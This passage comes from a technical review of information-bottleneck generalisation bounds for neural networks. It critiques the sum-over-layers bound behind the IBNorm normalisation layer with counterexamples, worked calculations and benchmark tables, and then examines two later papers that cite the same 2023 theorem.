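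The example given for the Wasserstein bound uses ten-layer networks built from rotations and scaling factors, with reported funnels at layers 3, 5 and 7, depending on the choice of factors. The calculation wrongly assumes that the layers after the funnel do not stretch distances. If c is the length of the network's overall weight vector, the factors up to the funnel multiply to 0.2c, so the later ones must multiply to 5. When this factor of 5 is included, the squared quantity to be minimised is 2c² at the supposed funnel and c² at the output, so the output has the smallest value in all three cases. These networks therefore contain no internal funnel, although the theorem still allows one in other networks.

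Dropout adds noise to a layer by setting each activation to zero with some probability q. For a layer with d neurons, He and colleagues prove that this multiplies the divergence between two distributions by at most 1 − q^d, because all d activations are zero with probability q^d. Multiplying these factors across the layers tightens the part of the bound that depends on the inputs, but not the part that depends on the labels.

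The effect is large only in very narrow networks. With q = 0.5 and two neurons per layer, ten layers reduce the input term to 6 per cent of its original size. With ten neurons per layer they reduce it only to 99 per cent, and with a hundred the reduction is negligible. Dropping individual weights gives an even weaker guarantee, because the exponent is then the number of weights between two layers. The proof also applies the same noise to new inputs, whereas engineers normally switch dropout off after training.

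Deeper and narrower networks generalised better in two further cases studied by He and colleagues, one with finitely many possible weights and one using an idealised random training rule called the Gibbs algorithm. The researchers leave open how far this extends beyond these examples.

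## The sum over layers, 2025 to 2026

Zou and colleagues published the sum-over-layers bound in October 2025 and revised it in January 2026. They proposed it to support a new kind of normalisation layer. The bound can be small only if every layer has little superfluous information, whereas the minimum-over-layers bound is small if a single layer has little superfluous information and an encoder that reveals little about the training set.

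A normalisation layer keeps a network's activations in a steady range during training. LayerNorm, common in language models, takes one example's activations, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned gain and shift. Zou and colleagues object that two layers can have the same mean and variance and still carry very different information about the label. Their alternative, IBNorm, pulls the activations towards their mean before standardising them. Zou and colleagues expect this to remove irrelevant detail, which they believe lies mostly in the extreme activations.

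For an activation at distance r from the mean, the linear version of IBNorm replaces r with r/λ, the logarithmic version with ln(1 + r/λ) and the tanh version with tanh(r/λ), where λ controls the strength of the compression.

The case for IBNorm has two steps. Theorem 1 in the paper states that, in a one-layer network, IBNorm gives a higher value of I(Y;T) − β I(X;T) than standard normalisation for every β from 0 to 1. Corollary 2 is the generalisation bound:

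gap ≤ Σ_l √( (I(X;T_l|Y) + C_S + log(2/δ)) / n )

Neither step in Zou and colleagues' argument that networks with IBNorm generalise better holds as written. The first step is that raising the value in Theorem 1 at every layer would shrink every term of the sum, because at β = 1 that value equals −I(X;T|Y). The second step infers better generalisation from the smaller sum.

### The constants that the sum omits

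On the way to their main theorem, Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a bound for a single layer. It applies if the learned encoder belongs to a finite set Φ_l that does not depend on the sample:

gap ≤ G_3 √( (I(X;T_l|Y) ln 2 + ln|Φ_l| + G_2) / n ) + G_1 / √n

A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so adding the right-hand sides for the other layers to a single-layer bound gives another valid bound, provided that each term keeps its constants. The sum is a weaker bound than the single-layer one, and weaker still than the minimum over layers.

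Corollary 2 omits G_1, G_2 and G_3. Omitting G_3 matters most, because it multiplies the whole square root and can grow exponentially with the superfluous information. C_S cannot absorb it, because C_S is only added to the information term. G_2 and G_3 also depend on the trained network's sensitivity to nuisance variables and on its losses, so they can differ between a network with LayerNorm and one with IBNorm. Zou and colleagues state that the two bounds differ only in their information terms, which is true only if one ignores these constants.

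Whether the published inequality is true depends on what C_S counts. The corollary describes it as depending on the size of the training set, while the proof makes it grow with the logarithm of the number of functions "associated with" a layer. There are two main ways to read this:

- If C_S counts every function the whole network can compute, the inequality holds for losses between 0 and 1. But the finite-class bound is then already smaller than each term of the sum, so the information terms play no part in making it true.
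- If C_S counts only the possible encoders up to layer l, the inequality can fail.

The published formula fails in a one-layer example with 2^20 equally likely inputs, half with each label, and a fixed layer that copies its input. The classifier above the layer stores the labels of 50,000 training examples and outputs 0 for every other input. It makes no training errors, but its generalisation gap is about 0.48. The layer keeps 19 bits of superfluous information and there is only one possible encoder, so with δ = 0.01 the formula gives a bound of about 0.025. Zou and colleagues do not consider such a case.

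### How the sum grows with depth

Even with its constants restored, the sum easily becomes vacuous. If a network has 24 layers and each term is 0.05, the sum is 1.2, although the smallest term alone would limit the gap to 0.05. GPT-2 with 355 million weights has 24 blocks with two normalisation layers each. With one term for each of these 48 layers, the terms would have to average less than 0.021 for the sum to stay below 1.

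The sum also depends on how one divides the network into layers. Inserting a layer that copies its input adds a term to the sum without changing the predictions or the generalisation gap. A bound that uses the minimum over layers increases only slightly, because the union bound has to include one more layer.

Because superfluous information never rises with depth, the information terms are largest in the early layers. Kawaguchi and colleagues give estimates for the four hidden layers of their best CIFAR-10 network. Dividing each estimate by the 15,000 training images and taking the square root gives 1.09, 1.01, 0.72 and 0.60, which add up to 3.4, nearly six times the smallest. The estimates are too high to use in a real bound, but the pattern would be the same for any network whose early layers keep more detail than its later ones. In the 2023 experiments, the average of the combined information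 over layers tracked the generalisation gap much less closely than the minimum did.

### Counting every possible encoder

The 2023 theorem avoids counting all the encoders in Φ_l by counting only those that training is likely to return. Zou and colleagues cite this part of the proof as their starting point, but their C_S contains the full count, so they lose what it gained. The two quantities are related by

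I(φ_l;S) ≤ H(φ_l) ≤ log₂|Φ_l|

Replacing the encoder-data information with the logarithm of the count therefore keeps the bound valid but can make it far larger. The term also no longer depends on training, so a network that has learned true labels and one that has memorised random labels have the same C_S if their architectures match.

Zou and colleagues treat C_S as a constant that depends only on the architecture, so they cancel it from their comparison because IBNorm adds no weights. But the information the encoder holds about its training data can differ between the two networks. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which an encoder that adapts more closely to the training set can reduce superfluous information more easily, but reveals more about that set. A constant that depends only on the architecture cannot reflect this tradeoff.

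C_S is so large that the comparison hardly matters. The smallest Llama language model in the experiments has about 60 million weights and was trained on about 10 million sequences of text. At 16 bits per weight, the natural logarithm of the number of possible settings is about 665 million. If C_S covers all the weights, each term of the sum is at least 8. An input of 512 tokens from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 has at most 7,700 bits of entropy, so removing all the superfluous information would lower a term by less than 0.001 per cent.

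A network with a smaller upper bound does not necessarily have a smaller generalisation gap. For example, a network with a bound of 0.20 and a gap of 0.08 generalises worse than one with a bound of 0.30 and a gap of 0.05.

### The linear version is LayerNorm

In the algorithm that Zou and colleagues give for IBNorm, compression comes first and standardisation second. If μ is the mean of the activations and σ their standard deviation, the linear version divides both the distance from the mean and the standard deviation by λ. Standardising then gives

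((x − μ)/λ) / (σ/λ) = (x − μ)/σ

This is LayerNorm's output, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that software adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The constant matters only if the activations hardly vary. With λ = 3, for example, activations of 2, 4 and 6 become 3.33, 4 and 4.67, but both sets standardise to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Zou and colleagues do not mention the equivalence, which contradicts Theorem 1, under which every version of IBNorm is strictly better than LayerNorm.

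The published measurements don't fit the algorithm either. For Gaussian inputs with variance 2, Zou and colleagues report that the linear version with λ = 4 lowers an entropy from 1.768 to 1.695. Dividing by 4 alone should lower it to about 0.38, and dividing and then standardising should give 1.42. They therefore probably measured a different operation from the one in the algorithm.

### Compression that keeps more information

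The logarithmic and tanh versions change the output, but the compression step itself removes no information. Both functions are strictly increasing, so one can recover the original activations from the compressed ones. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on this invertibility. Elsewhere in the proof, Zou and colleagues ignore the learned gain and shift because an invertible map leaves mutual information unchanged, and the same argument applies to the compression.

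Standardisation is the step that can lose information, because it discards the mean and spread of each example's activations. Compressing first can prevent some of that loss. Consider four equally likely inputs, a layer of three neurons and the tanh version with λ = 4:

| Label | Activations | After LayerNorm | After IBNorm (tanh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3, 1, 2 | −1.39, 0.46, 0.93 | −1.39, 0.47, 0.92 |
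| 0 | −30, 10, 20 | −1.39, 0.46, 0.93 | −1.41, 0.70, 0.71 |
| 1 | 3, −1, −2 | 1.39, −0.46, −0.93 | 1.39, −0.47, −0.92 |
| 1 | 30, −10, −20 | 1.39, −0.46, −0.93 | 1.41, −0.70, −0.71 |

LayerNorm gives the two inputs with each label the same output, so it keeps no superfluous information. IBNorm keeps all four inputs distinct, so it keeps one bit of superfluous information. Both keep one bit about the label. The value compared in Theorem 1 is 1 − β for LayerNorm and 1 − 2β for IBNorm, so LayerNorm does better whenever β is above zero. If we ignore the constant added to the variance, this is a counterexample to the theorem and to the claim that IBNorm always lowers I(X;T_l|Y).

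IBNorm could still lower the information in some networks. For instance, a computer can round the tanh of several extreme activations to the same value. But the proof doesn't use rounding or show that this effect would outweigh the one in the table.

### Why lower differential entropy is not enough

The proof of Theorem 1 tries to show that compression reduces differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables:

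h(T) = −∫ p(t) log₂ p(t) dt

Differential entropy, unlike the entropy of a discrete variable, depends on the unit of measurement. Dividing a single activation by 4 lowers its differential entropy by exactly 2 bits, even though multiplying by 4 recovers the original value. Mutual information is a difference between two differential entropies, I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X). If the activation is noisy, dividing it by 4 also shrinks the noise, so both entropies fall by 2 bits and the mutual information stays the same. If it has no noise, h(T|X) is minus infinity, and again a drop in h(T) does not imply any change in mutual information.

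The drop in h(T) can also disappear after standardisation. At variance 1, a Laplace distribution has a differential entropy of 1.35 nats, while a Gaussian, which has lighter tails, has 1.42. A suitable compression can turn a Laplace distribution into a Gaussian, so compressing and then standardising can raise the entropy.

The remaining steps have similar gaps. Zou and colleagues compare two representations by deriving an upper limit on how far each one's bottleneck value lies from the best possible value. They infer that the representation with the smaller limit is closer to the best, but it could still be farther away. They also assume that two representations drawn at random from a bounded space are almost certainly close together. However, two random points between 0 and 1 are within 0.1 of each other only 19 per cent of the time.

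Corollary 2 would not follow from Theorem 1 even if the theorem were correct. The theorem compares sample estimates of the information in two one-layer networks that have the same weights below the normalisation layer. The corollary requires comparing the true information at every layer of two deep networks, whose weights will usually differ after separate training.

Zou and colleagues also trained only the normalisation layers of a Llama model with 130 million weights and a GPT-2 model with 124 million, and measured higher bottleneck values with IBNorm than with the standard layers. Their estimator uses the similarities between 64 activation vectors, each scaled to length 1. If the vectors are all perpendicular, they are perfectly distinguishable and their entropy should be ln 64, or 4.16 nats, but the estimator gives 3.24. It gives less if the vectors are closer together, even if they are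 still easy to tell apart. It therefore responds to geometric compression, which need not lower mutual information.

### Test scores

The main experiments trained complete networks with each kind of layer. The language-model scores below are averages over six benchmarks of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The ViT models are transformers that classify ImageNet photographs, and their scores are test accuracies. All values are percentages.

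| Model | LayerNorm | IBNorm, linear | IBNorm, logarithmic | IBNorm, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 60M | 19.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 20.3 |
| Llama 130M | 19.4 | 19.8 | 20.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama 350M | 20.0 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 1B | 20.5 | 20.7 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| GPT-2 124M | 18.9 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 20.1 |
| GPT-2 355M | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.2 | 20.8 |
| ViT, 8 layers | 71.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| ViT-S/16 | 78.3 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 80.8 |
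| ViT-B/16 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 83.7 | 83.7 |

The logarithmic and tanh versions beat LayerNorm in every row. At one billion weights, the tanh version averaged 21.6 ± 0.5 over three runs and LayerNorm averaged 20.5 ± 0.4. IBNorm may well be a useful layer, but these gains are not evidence for the bound.

The linear version also beats LayerNorm in every row, although the two should be identical. On the 8-layer ViT, it gains 4.3 points, compared with 5.3 for the best version. Differences in training or in the code must therefore explain a large part of some gains. On an older set of language benchmarks, the average for the linear version of Llama 60M varied between 29.0 and 29.5 per cent as λ changed, though λ should have no effect. The logarithmic version beat LayerNorm there by only 0.4 points.

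ResNet-50, a convolutional image network, reached 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with BatchNorm, which standardises across a batch of examples, and 79.2 per cent with the logarithmic version of IBNorm. This comparison has a further problem, because the IBNorm runs used ten times as much weight decay, a penalty on large weights that itself affects generalisation. Zou and colleagues also searched over four values of λ, a setting the standard layers do not have.

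Most importantly, these scores measure test performance, not the generalisation gap, and they can rise because the model learns the training data better while the gap stays the same. The bound also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, but the language benchmarks differ from the web text used for training. For GPT-2 124M, the logarithmic version's gain came entirely from one instruction-following benchmark, which rose from 10 to 22 per cent while the other five fell slightly in total.

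Zou and colleagues report that IBNorm does less well on some reasoning tasks, where models produced shorter explanations with less explicit intermediate steps. They suggest using it in early and middle layers and ordinary normalisation in deeper ones, so that those keep more information. This may be good engineering advice, but it conflicts with a bound that falls whenever any layer loses superfluous information.

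### Other training objectives that cite the 2023 theorem

*Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* applies the 2023 theorem to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The paper's objective favours reasoning r that reveals little about the question q but much about the correct answer a. After dropping terms assumed to be constant, it minimises

L_IB = β H(r|q,a) − H(r|q)

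The paper derives a bound for the difference between training accuracy and accuracy on new questions. Its leading term, with n training questions, is

gap ≲ √( (L_IB + ‖Δθ‖² + log(1/δ)) / n )

Here ‖Δθ‖² is the squared distance that training moves the weights. It replaces the encoder-data information, so this bound, unlike Corollary 2, still has a term that depends on training. The training objective does not penalise this term, on the grounds that reinforcement learning usually changes a language model's weights very little. The experiments also omitted the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

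The bound doesn't make sense without its hidden constants. With β = 2, L_IB is negative if knowing the answer removes most of the uncertainty about the reasoning. For a long chain of reasoning, it could be negative enough to make the expression under the square root negative.

The method used is a further approximation that increases the randomness of tokens that contributed more than expected to a correct answer, and decreases it for tokens that contributed less. The best average score of a seven-billion-parameter model on three sets of competition problems rose from 31.5 to 33.7 per cent with one reinforcement-learning algorithm and from 40.6 to 42.7 per cent with another. As with IBNorm, these are test scores. The paper says that overfitting is rarely a concern in this kind of training, so a smaller generalisation gap is unlikely to explain the gains.

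A second use drops the encoder term. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that first predict attributes a person can understand, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predict the label from them. The attribute scores can carry extra information about the image, which makes them misleading as explanations. Galliamov and colleagues add a penalty on I(X;C), where C is the attribute layer, and cite the 2023 result as implying that a bottleneck objective may improve generalisation.

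Their penalty omits the encoder-data information and does not condition I(X;C) on the label, which would leave only the superfluous information. The 2023 theorem therefore does not show that lowering the penalty lowers the gap, because training could lower the penalty while fitting the encoder more closely to the training set. They give a separate guarantee, which compares upper bounds on the expected loss and requires a sufficiently small penalty.

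On photographs of birds, the penalty raised test accuracy for all seven models, by 0.4 to 4.7 percentage points. On a dataset of animals the results were mixed, and one model's accuracy fell from 83.6 to 82.3 per cent under one version of the penalty. Apart from any effect on generalisation, the penalty is useful for directly discouraging hidden information, because it limits what the attribute scores reveal about the image.
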